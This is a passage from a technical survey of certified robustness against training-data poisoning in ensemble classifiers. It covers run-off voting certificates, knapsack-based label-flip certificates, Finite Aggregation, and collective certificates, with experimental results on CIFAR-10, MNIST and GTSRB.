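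The procedure uses only the vote counts, so it also gives top-k certificates for Deep Partition Aggregation. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that it could replace the recursion in a run-off, and they mention correcting an error in the recursion from an early preprint of the run-off paper. The base cases above come from the published version and match the closed formula. Hammoudeh and Lowd's supplement misprints "max" as "min" in the base case, so implementing it as printed gives a sound certificate that is much too weak.

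The top-k problem is also closely related to the least-cost calculation for patches, as another short derivation shows. If the attacker corrupts t models that voted for y₀, the other models' votes are the clean votes. The label y₀ keeps v(y₀) − t of them and the rivals keep all of theirs. The attack succeeds if the smallest tie cost computed from these clean votes is at most t. A rival with gap g now trails by g − t, or by nothing if g ≤ t, so the condition is that these shortfalls add up to at most t for the k strongest rivals. The smallest such t is the largest of the k numbers

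⌈(sum of the m largest of these k gaps)/(m + 1)⌉ for m = 1, …, k.

For k = 1 this is the half-gap certificate, and for k = 2 it is the formula for two rivals. If the attacker has enough of y₀'s voters to corrupt, a certifier can therefore compute the answer for any k by sorting and summing the gaps.

### Where the run-off certificate is only a lower bound

The first-round number A is exact under the free-vote assumption, except in ensembles where y₀ has almost no votes. The second-round number B may be too low because it is the larger of two requirements, which assumes that the same corrupted models can always meet both. Sometimes they can't.

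In a small example of the problem, thirteen models give 7 first-round votes to Panda, 4 to Dog and 2 to Cat. All the Dog voters prefer Cat to Panda, and both Cat voters prefer Panda to Dog. Ties are broken in the order Cat, Dog, Panda. Panda and Dog are the finalists, and Panda wins the second round by 9 to 4.

Cat would lose to Panda by only 7 to 6, so corrupting one model could reverse the result. Cat is two votes behind Dog in the first round, and one corrupted Dog voter would tie them, which makes Cat a finalist. Both requirements are 1, so B is 1 and the certificate doesn't guarantee robustness to even one corrupted model.

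No single corruption succeeds. To get Cat past Dog, the attacker must corrupt a Dog voter, but that model already preferred Cat to Panda, so Panda still wins by 7 to 6. To reverse the result between Cat and Panda, the attacker must corrupt a Panda voter, but then Cat has only 3 first-round votes against Dog's 4. The attacker therefore needs to corrupt two voters, one Dog voter and one Panda voter.

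The certificate is still sound because it can only underestimate the number of corruptions needed. An exact version would have to handle both requirements together, for instance by grouping the models according to their first choice and their preference between y and y₀. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe their run-off guarantee as a lower bound.

### What the run-off gained

Rezaei and colleagues tested the run-off on Deep Partition Aggregation. They used the same trained models for the plain vote and the run-off, so the differences in the table come entirely from how the votes were counted and certified. Certified accuracies are in percent, and the third column gives the number of insertions and deletions allowed.

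| Dataset | Models | Changes | Plain vote | Run-off | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 100 | 92.11 | 92.38 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 500 | 32.42 | 37.15 | 4.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44 | 49.09 | 2.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 10 | 44.31 | 46.14 | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 40 | 18.99 | 23.16 | 4.17 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 49.12 | 51.34 | 2.22 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 5 | 46.16 | 46.09 | −0.07 |
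| GTSRB | 100 | 20 | 22.84 | 26.86 | 4.02 |

The largest gains on the three datasets were 4.73, 4.17 and 4.02 points. The maxima given in the paper's text for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 3.14 and 3.18 points, are actually the gains at the largest attack sizes tested. Over 16 repetitions on CIFAR-10 with 50 models, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so random variation in training can't account for the improvement.

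The run-off helps most against large attacks. It can do slightly worse against small ones, because clean accuracy falls a little when models that misclassify an image help choose between the finalists.

The run-off changes only how votes are counted, so it needs no extra training and takes less training time than Finite Aggregation, the main alternative at the time. Wang, Levine and Feizi introduced Finite Aggregation in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). It trains more models on overlapping parts of the data. For CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues trained the models for the run-off in about 3 hours on one graphics card, while Finite Aggregation with 16 times as many models took about 47.3 hours. Finite Aggregation certified slightly more images against 10 changes (46.52%, compared with 46.14% for the run-off),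 but the run-off certified more from 20 changes onwards. At 40 changes, the run-off certified 23.16% and Finite Aggregation 21.99%.

The paper's headline claim is much larger, an improvement of 12 to 27 points over the previous best. It comes from combining the run-off with a boosted ensemble, which an anonymous reviewer suggested. The boosted version trains several models with different random seeds on each part and averages their scores before voting. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and up to 20 changes, in percent:

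| Method | Models per part | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 1 | 19.36 |
| Run-off | 1 | 21.30 |
| Finite Aggregation | 32 | 19.93 |
| Boosted, plain vote | 16 | 25.97 |
| Boosted, run-off | 16 | 27.47 |
| Boosted, plain vote | 32 | 46.95 |
| Boosted, run-off | 32 | 47.61 |

The best result is 27.68 points above Finite Aggregation, but boosting accounts for 27.02 of those points and the run-off for only 0.66. The effect of boosting is surprising because going from 16 to 32 models per part added 21 points here, while doubling the number of models changed the boosted plain vote by less than one point in every other setting that Rezaei and colleagues report. This setting would be worth replicating before anyone relies on the 27-point figure. The run-off's gains of up to about 4 points do not depend on this result.

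### Feature Partition Aggregation with each voting rule

Hammoudeh and Lowd applied both rules to ensembles that divide the features among the models, using the same formulas with features in place of training examples. They compared the ensembles' median guarantee with that of an improved version of randomized ablation, the older defence that classifies many copies of an input with random features hidden. The median guarantee is the largest number of corrupted features for which at least half of the test inputs are correctly predicted and certified.

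| Dataset | Plain vote | Run-off | Randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| MNIST | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Weather | 4 | – | 1 |
| Ames | 3 | – | 1 |

The voting rule matters most on MNIST, where the plain vote does worse than randomized ablation but the run-off does better. The Weather task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C, and the Ames task is to predict a house price to within 15%. Hammoudeh and Lowd turn both into two-label problems, for which the two voting rules are identical because both labels always reach the second round.

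The difference between the defences is also larger than the numbers show. Randomized ablation protects only against changes to the test input, and its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. Feature Partition Aggregation also covers changes to the same features throughout the training set. It certified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 predictions with 25 corrupted pixels, even if the attacker had changed those pixels in all 50,000 training images, or 1.25 million pixels in total.

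The ensembles with the largest guarantees were less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble with a median guarantee of 13 pixels classified 62.4% of images correctly. A smaller ensemble with a median of 10 reached 75.0%, compared with 64.7% for randomized ablation at the same median. On MNIST, accuracy was 87.2% at a median of 12 and 96.1% at 10. Giving each model regularly spaced pixels instead of a random selection raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST.

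Certification is fast because each model runs only once per input. A CIFAR-10 prediction took 7.3 milliseconds with 115 models, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation, which classified 100,000 copies of the input. Training the 115 models one after another took about ten times as long as training randomized ablation's single model, but the 115 models are independent, so they can be trained in parallel.

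A guarantee against any set of corrupted pixels also covers patches of every shape. With 180 models, Feature Partition Aggregation certified 38.53% of CIFAR-10 images against any 24 corrupted pixels using the plain vote, and 41.60% using the run-off. For a 5 × 5 patch, the figures were 37.77% and 40.95%. Derandomized smoothing certified 57.69% against the same patch, so it is the better choice when the defender knows the patch's shape. For 24-pixel rectangles, however, its certified accuracy ranged from zero to 72.68% depending on their proportions, while Feature Partition Aggregation's stayed the same.

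## Knapsack certificates when some votes cost more to change

The half-gap certificate counts corrupted models and assumes that altering one training example is enough to corrupt a model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the unit-cost assumption. It can make the certificate miss most of an ensemble's robustness. If a defender splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among ten models, each model learns from 5,000 labels, and changing one of those labels may not affect its vote, but the half-gap certificate can still cover at most five changes.

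Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop the assumption for attackers who can change only labels. For each voter and each label, their certifier, EnsembleCert, first calculates the fewest training labels an attacker must alter to make that voter choose that label. It then finds the set of vote changes that changes the ensemble's prediction while altering the fewest training labels in total.

### What the prices add

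Suppose four voters choose A and one chooses B. Switching the A voters to B takes 2, 3, 4 and 5 altered labels respectively. B wins by 3 votes to 2 if two of them switch. If we assume only that each switch takes at least one altered label, two altered labels might be enough for B to win, so the guarantee covers only one. If we use the actual numbers, B needs at least 2 + 3 = 5 altered labels, so the guarantee covers four.

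Hammoudeh and Lowd proved in 2022 that, with two labels, the certifier only has to take the votes that need the fewest changes to flip, add up those changes for just enough votes to overturn the majority, and subtract one. Their ensembles predict numbers, such as house prices, by taking the median of the models' predictions. Whether the median can rise above a threshold is equivalent to whether "above" can win a vote against "below".

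However, they had no efficient way to find how many changes to a voter's data it takes to flip its vote. Their general method trains one model on all of the voter's data and one more with each example left out in turn. If all these models agree, an attacker must delete at least two examples to flip the vote. For a voter with n examples, proving this takes n + 1 models. Proving that an attacker must delete at least three takes on the order of n² models, so their experiments stopped at two. The method covers only deletions.

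Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe EnsembleCert as the first certifier for partition ensembles to use knowledge of the voters' inner workings. Counting the changes needed to flip each vote separately is an older idea, but EnsembleCert extends it to any number of labels and can find much higher counts.

### The cheapest successful attack as an integer program

Let pᵢ(y) be the price of making voter i choose label y, which is zero for the label it already chooses. Let xᵢ(y) be 1 if voter i chooses y after the attack and 0 otherwise. To find the cheapest way of making a rival c win, the certifier minimises the total price

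Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) xᵢ(y)

under two conditions:

- Each voter chooses exactly one label, so Σ_y xᵢ(y) = 1 for every i.
- Label c has at least as many votes as every other label, and at least one more than any label that would beat it in a tie.

If the smallest successful attack over all rivals alters M labels, the ensemble tolerates M − 1. The number of labels an attacker must alter to change several votes is the sum of the numbers for each vote, because the voters learn from separate labels. If the number for each vote is exact, so is the certificate. It no longer depends on the free-vote assumption, since it uses the number of label changes each vote actually requires.

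Trying every setting of these variables is infeasible, since 50 voters and ten labels give about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ settings for each rival. Keeping only the settings in which each voter chooses exactly one label would still leave 10⁵⁰.

### Why a rival need only overtake the original winner

Mohgaonkar and colleagues simplify the program by requiring the rival to overtake only the original winner y₀, even if a third label ends up ahead of both. This can underestimate the cost of making a particular rival win. Suppose eleven votes each cost 1 to change, with 6 for A, 5 for B and none for C, and ties count against A. Moving three votes from A to C leaves A and C with 3 each, but B wins with 5. To make C win, the attacker has to change four votes.

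The smallest cost over all rivals is still the same. In the example, the lowest-cost attack under either condition is to make B win by changing a single vote.

In general, the simplified and original problems have the same minimum cost over all rivals. Removing conditions can never raise a minimum, so the simplified minimum is no higher than the original. Conversely, in the cheapest solution of the simplified problem over all rivals, some rival is ahead of y₀, so a label z other than y₀ wins. That solution is therefore also a successful attack for z in the original problem, so the original minimum is no higher than the simplified one.

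### The knapsack calculation

The certifier now has to close one vote gap as cheaply as possible. For a given rival c, only these changes can help the attacker:

| Voter's present choice | New choice | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| y₀ | c | 2 |
| y₀ | the cheapest other label | 1 |
| a third label | c | 1 |

A voter can also keep its vote, which requires no altered labels. Choosing a vote for each voter is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, where the goal is to pick exactly one item from each of several groups to get the greatest value within a weight limit. Each voter is a group and its possible votes are the items. Mohgaonkar and colleagues convert the problem to the standard form by setting each item's value to the number of altered labels the attacker saves and its weight to the gap reduction the attacker forgoes.

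Dynamic programming solves it by adding one voter at a time. Let F(i, q) be the lowest price at which the attacker can reduce the gap by at least q using only the first i voters. Then

F(i, q) = the minimum, over voter i's options, of price + F(i − 1, max(q − reduction, 0)).

The starting values are F(0, 0) = 0 and F(0, q) = ∞ for q > 0. With N voters and a gap of g, the answer is F(N, g).

In the example with prices 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gap is 3. We now add a third label, C. The voter who would switch to B for 5 would switch to C for 1, every other switch to C costs at least 5, and ties go to B. The table gives the lowest price for each gap reduction, with and without C.

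| Voters considered | Reduce gap by 1 | Reduce gap by 2 | Reduce gap by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | impossible |
| First two | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| First three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All four, without C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All four, with C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With C available, the attacker can move one voter from A to B by altering two labels and another from A to C by altering one. A and B then have two votes each, and B wins the tie. The smallest successful attack now alters three labels instead of five, so the guarantee falls from four altered labels to two. A certifier that checks only switches to B would miss this attack.

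The gap is at most N + 1 and each voter has at most three options, so the calculation takes on the order of N² steps for each rival. For 50 voters and ten labels, the total is fewer than 70,000 steps. Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general, but here each change reduces the gap by 0, 1 or 2, which keeps the table small.

### Finding the prices with very wide networks

The harder task is finding out how a network would have voted if it had been trained on different labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid retraining by using a known result: as a network's layers become wider, training it approaches a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between the new input and each training example. For a neural network, this measure is the neural tangent kernel, which is computed from the gradients of the network's output.

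In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) used this limit to derive LabelCert, the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks. LabelCert combines the attack and the training in one mixed-integer linear program, which has both whole-number and continuous variables. Such programs quickly become too slow to solve as they grow. Gosch and colleagues say LabelCert is practical for two-class tasks with 20 to 40 labels.

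An exact certificate for one model can guarantee less than a cautious certificate for another. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML graph dataset with 10% of the labels altered, LabelCert's certified accuracy was 32.6%. Gosch and colleagues reached 36.2% with a partition ensemble that adds guessed labels to each part and uses the half-gap certificate. With 5% altered, LabelCert's figure was slightly higher, at 68.7% against 66.5%, but the ensemble's result varied too much between runs to show which was better.

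ScaLabelCert, the method that supplies EnsembleCert's prices, makes the problem easier by regularising the model strongly, which limits how much it can adapt to individual training examples. A wide network trained with one common loss function is equivalent to a support vector machine, a classifier that gives each training example a weight between 0 and a chosen cap C. Let Q(i, j) be the similarity between examples i and j. If

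C × Σⱼ |Q(i, j)| ≤ 1 for every training example i,

then every weight equals C, whatever the labels are. This is because, under the condition, raising a weight never makes the training objective worse, so training raises each weight to the cap.

The labels then affect the prediction in a very simple way. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for an input t is the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, i),

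where yᵢ is the label of example i. Each training example in effect votes for its own label, with a weight equal to its similarity to t. To find the price, the certifier sorts the examples by how much they support the current prediction and flips the strongest until the sign changes. If four examples contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, the total is 10. Flipping the strongest reduces it to 2, and flipping the next reduces it to −4, so the price is 2. Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps for n examples.

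With more than two classes, the model calculates a score for each class and predicts the highest. Finding the exact price of a particular class is then NP-hard, so ScaLabelCert calculates two bounds:

- The lower bound is the fewest changes that lift the class above the current winner, even if a third class ends up ahead.
- The upper bound is the size of an actual set of changes that makes the class win, which a greedy search finds.

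EnsembleCert remains sound if it uses lower bounds on the number of changes needed to flip each vote. Running it again with the upper bounds shows how much higher the true guarantee could be, and in Mohgaonkar and colleagues' experiments the two results were almost the same. With two classes, the number of changes needed to flip each vote is computed exactly. For a single model trained on all the data, the certificate is exact with any number of classes, because only the rival class that needs the fewest changes to win matters, and the argument about overtaking the original winner applies again.

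The method also covers kernel regression, which is equivalent to a wide network trained to minimise squared error. Each training label's influence then depends on the similarities and a regularisation strength λ, but not on the labels themselves, so the same sorting procedure works for any λ.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Mohgaonkar and colleagues first extracted image features with networks trained without labels and then applied the kernel methods to those features. They report the median number of label changes that the ensemble tolerates, counting only images it classifies correctly. These are the results for strongly regularised kernel regression, with the highest guarantee that the half-gap certificate could give any image:

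| Dataset | Parts | Median label changes tolerated | Half-gap maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 | 500 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 6 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 | 600 |

With few parts, nearly all of the guarantee comes from the number of label changes needed to flip each vote. On CIFAR-10, ten voters tolerate 27% more changes than 1,000 voters, and on MNIST, 12 voters tolerate more than four times as many as 1,200. As the parts shrink, a single altered label can flip more of the votes, and EnsembleCert's result converges to the half-gap certificate.

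The advantage of using few parts depends on strong regularisation, and the CIFAR-10 result uses λ = 100. At λ = 0.01, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts, and the trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. A few altered labels can change a weakly regularised model's prediction even when it was trained on thousands, so the true number of changes needed to alter its vote is close to one, and knowing that number does little to improve the certificate. With support vector machines as voters, the median on CIFAR-10 stayed roughly constant as the number of parts grew, until it equalled the median from the half-gap certificate.

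Levine and Feizi reached higher medians than these with the half-gap certificate and more conventional voters, at 392 label changes on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 on MNIST with 1,200. Their measure is also stricter because it counts all test images, including misclassified ones. A median over only correctly classified images does not fall when a model loses accuracy. This matters here because strong regularisation can reduce accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive for support vector machines on CIFAR-10. Their experiments therefore show that some robust voters do not need many parts, but they do not show that a small ensemble is the best defence available.

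They also question whether the defender should partition the data at all. One support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 certified some images against 1,000 altered labels, 2% of the training set. An ensemble of 1,000 voters with the half-gap certificate cannot certify any image against more than 500. In their comparisons, a single model had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same type. They could not run this test for kernel regression on the full datasets, because kernel regression needs the similarity between every pair of training images.

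EnsembleCert takes much longer to run than the half-gap certificate. On CIFAR-10, the average time per image rose from about 5 seconds with 50 parts to almost two minutes with 500. On MNIST, it ranged from 8 seconds to around four minutes. At 5 seconds each, processing the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one after another would take about 14 hours.

### Where the guarantee applies

ScaLabelCert counts only the label changes needed to change each vote. An attacker who alters, inserts or deletes training images can change the similarities as well as the labels. The knapsack step would still work with counts of altered images, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe computing those counts efficiently as an open challenge. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies wide networks against altered features using the same kernel limit,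 but it relies on a mixed-integer program, as LabelCert does.

The equivalence with kernel methods is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, with high probability the outputs differ by at most a constant times ln w / √w. Widening that layer from 1,000 units to a million reduces this bound by a factor of only about 16. A prediction close to the decision boundary could therefore change in a real network even though it is certified as safe. A defender can avoid this by using the kernel method itself as the voter, since the certificate applies to it directly.

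EnsembleCert can also use other sources for the minimum number of changes needed to switch a vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested it on ordinary linear classifiers, using a method that bounds how far poisoned labels can push a model's weights during training. For each voter, this method gives only the number of changes below which the vote is certain to stay the same, so they used that number for every rival label. The ensemble's certified accuracy was still well above the half-gap result, but the amount of computation limited the test to CIFAR-10 split into a few parts.

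### Certifying the training process itself

A certifier can avoid the infinite-width limit by including every step of ordinary training in the calculation. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single program. Its variables include the altered training data, the model's weights after each training step and the final test predictions. Its constraints reproduce how training computes the loss, gradients and weight updates. Many of these constraints multiply one variable by another, so the program is quadratic and harder to solve than LabelCert's linear one.

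Every solution that meets the constraints is a working attack. While the solver searches for stronger attacks, it also lowers an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the strongest attack found equals that bound, the result is exact for the actual finite model, without a voting scheme or an infinite-width approximation. The program can cover changed labels, altered features and completely replaced examples. The guarantee holds for one fixed set of starting weights and one fixed order of the training data, and a poisoned example must take the original's place in that order.

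The method works only for very small problems so far. Although the program can describe networks with several layers, all the experiments used a single linear layer. The training sets had between 80 and 320 examples, with at most ten features each. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only when at most five labels were altered. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger attacks, the solver's bound was still a sound certificate, but not exact. Earlier methods that bound the weights step by step certified nothing in these experiments.

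In principle, a program like this could calculate how hard it is to change each vote, as EnsembleCert requires, when the voters are ordinary networks. With the data split into 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 voter learns from only 50 images, fewer examples than Sosnin and colleagues used, although each image has far more features. But for the voters that Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested, these calculations added little when the data was split that finely. They help most when each voter learns from thousands of examples, far more than exact certification of training can handle.

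## When one change reaches several voters or several predictions

EnsembleCert can add up the numbers of label changes needed to flip each vote because each training label belongs to only one voter. If the voters' training sets overlap, one poisoned example can change several votes at once, and different examples can affect different sets of voters. A similar problem arises without overlap when a defender asks how many predictions in a test set one attack can change, because every corrupted model votes on every test input.

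### Finite Aggregation

An attacker on a partition ensemble can pick out the models that vote for the true label and corrupt only those. Overlap can take away some of that choice. Finite Aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, builds its training sets in two steps:

1. A hash function splits the training data into k × d small parts.
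2. A second, fixed rule sends each part to d of the k × d models, so that every model receives d parts.

Each model then learns from about 1/k of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation with k parts, and the two methods are identical when d = 1. For k = 250 and d = 16, there are 4,000 models. A poisoned example reaches 16 of them, but the attacker can choose from only 4,000 groups of 16, and few of these groups consist entirely of models that vote for the true label.

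For a given rival y, let a model's weight be the most that corrupting it can reduce the vote gap g(y). As before, this is 2 for a true-label voter, 1 for a third-label voter and 0 for a model that already votes for y. The power of a part is the total weight of the d models it reaches. The prediction is safe against r insertions or deletions if, for every rival y,

the sum of the r largest powers < g(y).

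When d = 1, the largest powers are normally all 2, and the rule becomes the half-gap certificate.

A small example from the paper shows the benefit. Six models with separate training data cast three votes for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. Cat leads dog by 2, so corrupting one cat voter can produce a tie. The second case has twelve models in a ring, with votes in the same proportions and every second model voting cat. Each part of the training data reaches two neighbouring models, only one of which votes cat. Changing one part can therefore close the gap by at most 3, 2 from the cat voter and 1 from the other, which is not enough for a tie because cat now leads by 4.

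On real data, the overlapping models were about as accurate as those trained on separate parts, but they required d times as much training. Wang, Levine and Feizi also applied the half-gap reasoning, which gives every part the maximum power of 2d, to the overlapping models. Compared with this reasoning, using the actual powers on CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and d = 16 raised the guarantee for 50.4% of test images, by 3.2 changes on average. With k = 50 and d = 32, it raised the guarantee for 37.9% of images, by 1.2 changes on average.

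### When adding the effects overstates the attack

The certificate adds the powers of the poisoned parts as if no two parts reached the same model. If two do, the sum counts that model twice, although the attacker can change its vote only once.

Suppose seven models all vote cat, and the data has six parts. One model learns from all six, and each of the others learns from a different one. Each part therefore reaches two models and has a power of 4. The gap to any rival is 7. Two changes have a combined power of 8, so the certificate allows for only one change. But two changes can corrupt at most three models, the shared one and two others. Cat would still win by 4 to 3, so the ensemble actually tolerates two changes. Finite Aggregation spreads its parts more evenly, which makes such underestimates rarer but doesn't rule them out.

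Removing the double counting is hard in general because the certifier would have to find the fewest parts that together reach enough models, which is the partial set cover problem. In their 2022 work on certified regression, Hammoudeh and Lowd use this link to show that computing the exact certificate is NP-hard for arbitrary overlap, even for a single prediction with two labels. Their proof does not establish whether it is also NP-hard for the regular pattern of overlap that Finite Aggregation uses.

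A greedy method, which repeatedly picks the part that reaches the most remaining models, finds an attack quickly but may use more parts than the best attack. A sound certificate therefore has to divide the greedy count by a worst-case factor, and Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this usually cancels the benefit of overlap. They use an integer program instead, which modern solvers often finish in a few seconds. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid lower bound on the number of changes.

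The same program can also handle models that take more than one change to corrupt. This combines overlap with the per-model change counts used in the knapsack certificates, but it covers only deletions. With the largest number of parts tested on each of six datasets, the combination gave the best guarantees of the paper's four ensemble methods.

### Two rivals at once

A run-off election also needs a two-rival certificate. When the voters train on separate data, the recursion computes this certificate from the two vote gaps alone, because it doesn't matter which of the leader's voters the attacker corrupts.

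With overlap, one change corrupts a whole group of models, and the attacker can divide their votes between the two rivals. The effect also depends on which of those models earlier changes had already corrupted. The two gaps therefore no longer fully describe the attacker's position, and a table indexed only by them cannot give the answer.

Rezaei and colleagues replace the recursion with a bound on the sum of the gaps. If both rivals overtake the label y₀, both gaps have fallen to zero or below, so their sum has fallen by at least g₁ + g₂. Corrupting one of y₀'s voters reduces the sum by at most 3, and corrupting a voter for a fourth label reduces it by at most 1. Corrupting a model that already votes for one of the two rivals cannot reduce the sum, since switching to the other rival lowers one gap and raises the other. The certifier adds these weights over the models each part reaches, sorts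 the parts from largest total to smallest, and counts how many are needed for the running sum to reach g₁ + g₂. The certificate is the largest of this count and the separate counts for each rival.

In the ring of twelve models, suppose that ties now go to cat. The gaps to dog and deer are then both 5. A part that reaches a cat voter and a bird voter has power 3 against either rival, so each separate count is 2. In the summed bound, the same part has power 3 + 1 = 4, so two such parts cover only 8 of the required 10, and the certificate is 3. This is the true answer, because two changes leave cat with four votes and dog and deer with at most eight between them, and they would need five each to beat cat.

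When the training data is separate, the three counts reduce to the three terms of the closed formula given earlier, which is exact. If it overlaps, the counts give only a lower bound, partly because they still include shared models twice.

The run-off gained about as much on overlapping ensembles as on separate ones. These are certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 with k = 250, in percent, with d = 16 for Finite Aggregation:

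| Insertions or deletions | Separate parts, plain vote | Finite Aggregation, plain vote | Finite Aggregation, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.31 | 46.52 | 48.33 |
| 20 | 34.01 | 37.56 | 40.71 |
| 50 | 13.55 | 15.79 | 20.52 |

In this setting, unlike with k = 50, Finite Aggregation with a run-off also did better than the boosted ensemble that required the same amount of training. The boosted ensemble reached 19.83% at 50 changes.

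### Why separate guarantees understate the whole

All the certificates so far protect one prediction at a time. To bound accuracy on a test set, a defender can count the certified predictions, but this count assumes that the attacker can make a different attack for every input. In reality there is only one poisoned training set. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three models and three images:

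| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | wrong | right | right |
| Second | right | wrong | right |
| Third | right | right | wrong |

The ensemble classifies every image correctly by two votes to one. An attacker who corrupts one model can change any one of the predictions, so none of them has a certificate and the separate count is zero. But corrupting Model 1 cannot change the first image's result, because Models 2 and 3 are both right about it. The same holds for Model 2 and the second image, and for Model 3 and the third, so at least one prediction survives whichever model the attacker corrupts.

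A collective certificate is a lower bound on how many predictions stay the same under any single attack. It does not identify which predictions those are, so it helps a defender who cares about overall accuracy but not someone who needs one particular prediction to be right. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) applies the same reasoning to graph neural networks, which make many predictions from one shared graph. A change to the graph affects only predictions in its neighbourhood, so no single altered graph is equally effective against every prediction.

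For one poisoned example, a certifier can try each part of the training set. Wang, Levine and Feizi did this with CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts. Certifying each prediction separately guaranteed 67.85% accuracy, while checking the predictions together guaranteed 68.79%. On MNIST there was no difference. For ten poisoned examples, the certifier would have to try about 10¹⁰ combinations of parts.

### The worst attack as an integer program

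Chen and colleagues search for the most damaging attack with a binary integer program, in which every variable is 0 or 1. They developed it for bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the training data and takes a vote. The program has these elements:

- **Attack:** P(i) is 1 if the attacker alters training example i, and at most r of these variables can be 1.
- **Corrupted models:** a model is corrupted if its sample contains at least one altered example.
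- **Changed predictions:** a test prediction changes if, for some rival, the total weight of the corrupted models is at least the vote gap. The weights are again 2, 1 and 0.
- **Objective:** the program maximises the number of changed predictions.

If an attacker can change at most C of the M test predictions, at least M − C remain unchanged. To guarantee accuracy, the certifier includes only the inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly. The program counts each corrupted model once, however many altered examples its sample contains, which avoids the double counting in Finite Aggregation's certificate. With a single test input, the program gives the exact certificate for that prediction.

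Chen and colleagues call the result tight, meaning that it is exact under the free-vote assumption. Some choice of r examples, and some set of answers from the corrupted models, changes exactly C predictions. The assumption lets the attacker choose each corrupted model's answer separately for every test input, which may not be possible with a real poisoned model.

They also state, correctly, that the program is NP-hard, but their proof only rewrites it as a standard integer program, which can be done for easy problems too. The covering argument does prove it. When all the models agree on a test input, changing the prediction requires altered examples that together reach about half the models. Finding the fewest such examples is a partial set cover problem, so even the program for a single test input is NP-hard when the samples can overlap in any way.

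### Hash bagging

Random samples make bagging easy to attack. With 50 models that each learn from 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, an image belongs to one sample on average, but by chance about 20 images should fall in six samples and a few in seven. Changes to five well-chosen images can therefore reach more than half the models, and Chen and colleagues' certificate fell to zero at five changes.

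Hash bagging therefore replaces bagging's random samples with hash-based ones. If each model should learn from K of the N training examples, one hash function divides the data into about N/K separate parts, and each part trains one model. If the defender wants more models, a second hash function divides the same data differently. An inserted or deleted example reaches at most one model for each hash function. With a single hash function, the method is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

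Using one variable per model instead of one per training example makes the program much smaller. For 50 models and 50,000 images, the number of possible settings falls from 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰. The result is still exact under the free-vote assumption, because an attacker who inserts new examples can choose ones that hash to any desired model in each division.

The overlap from extra hash functions did not help, unlike the overlap in Finite Aggregation. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the guarantee was highest when the samples did not overlap and declined slightly as Chen and colleagues added models beyond that point. This is probably because the attacker can pick the best model in each division independently. Finite Aggregation ties every part to a fixed group of models, which leaves the attacker fewer combinations.

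### Making the program solvable

Before running the solver, Chen and colleagues remove every prediction that no attack within the budget can change, which does not affect the solver's answer. If one insertion or deletion reaches at most h models, r such changes can lower a gap by at most 2hr, so any prediction with a larger gap is safe.

They then split the remaining inputs into batches and compute the maximum number of predictions that an attacker with the full budget could change in each batch. The sum of these maximums is an upper bound on the total number of changed predictions, because a single attack cannot exceed any batch's maximum. The running time grows only linearly with the number of batches. The bound is looser than the full program's because it lets the attacker use a different attack on each batch. With one input per batch, the method is the same as counting separate certificates,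 and it guarantees nothing in the three-image example.

Larger batches should therefore give better certificates, but only if the solver can finish them. If it stops early, its bound is still sound. Chen and colleagues gave the solver two seconds per test input. For the smallest attack on CIFAR-10 with 50 models, batches of 75 guaranteed 17.6% of the predictions that had no separate certificate, while batches of 200 guaranteed only 8.2%. For large attacks, the larger batches did better.

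The table shows certified accuracy for hash bagging with non-overlapping samples, in percent. Each row uses the same models and votes throughout.

| Dataset | Models | Insertions or deletions | Separate certificates | Whole test set, limited time | In batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 86.35 | 87.19 | 87.16 |
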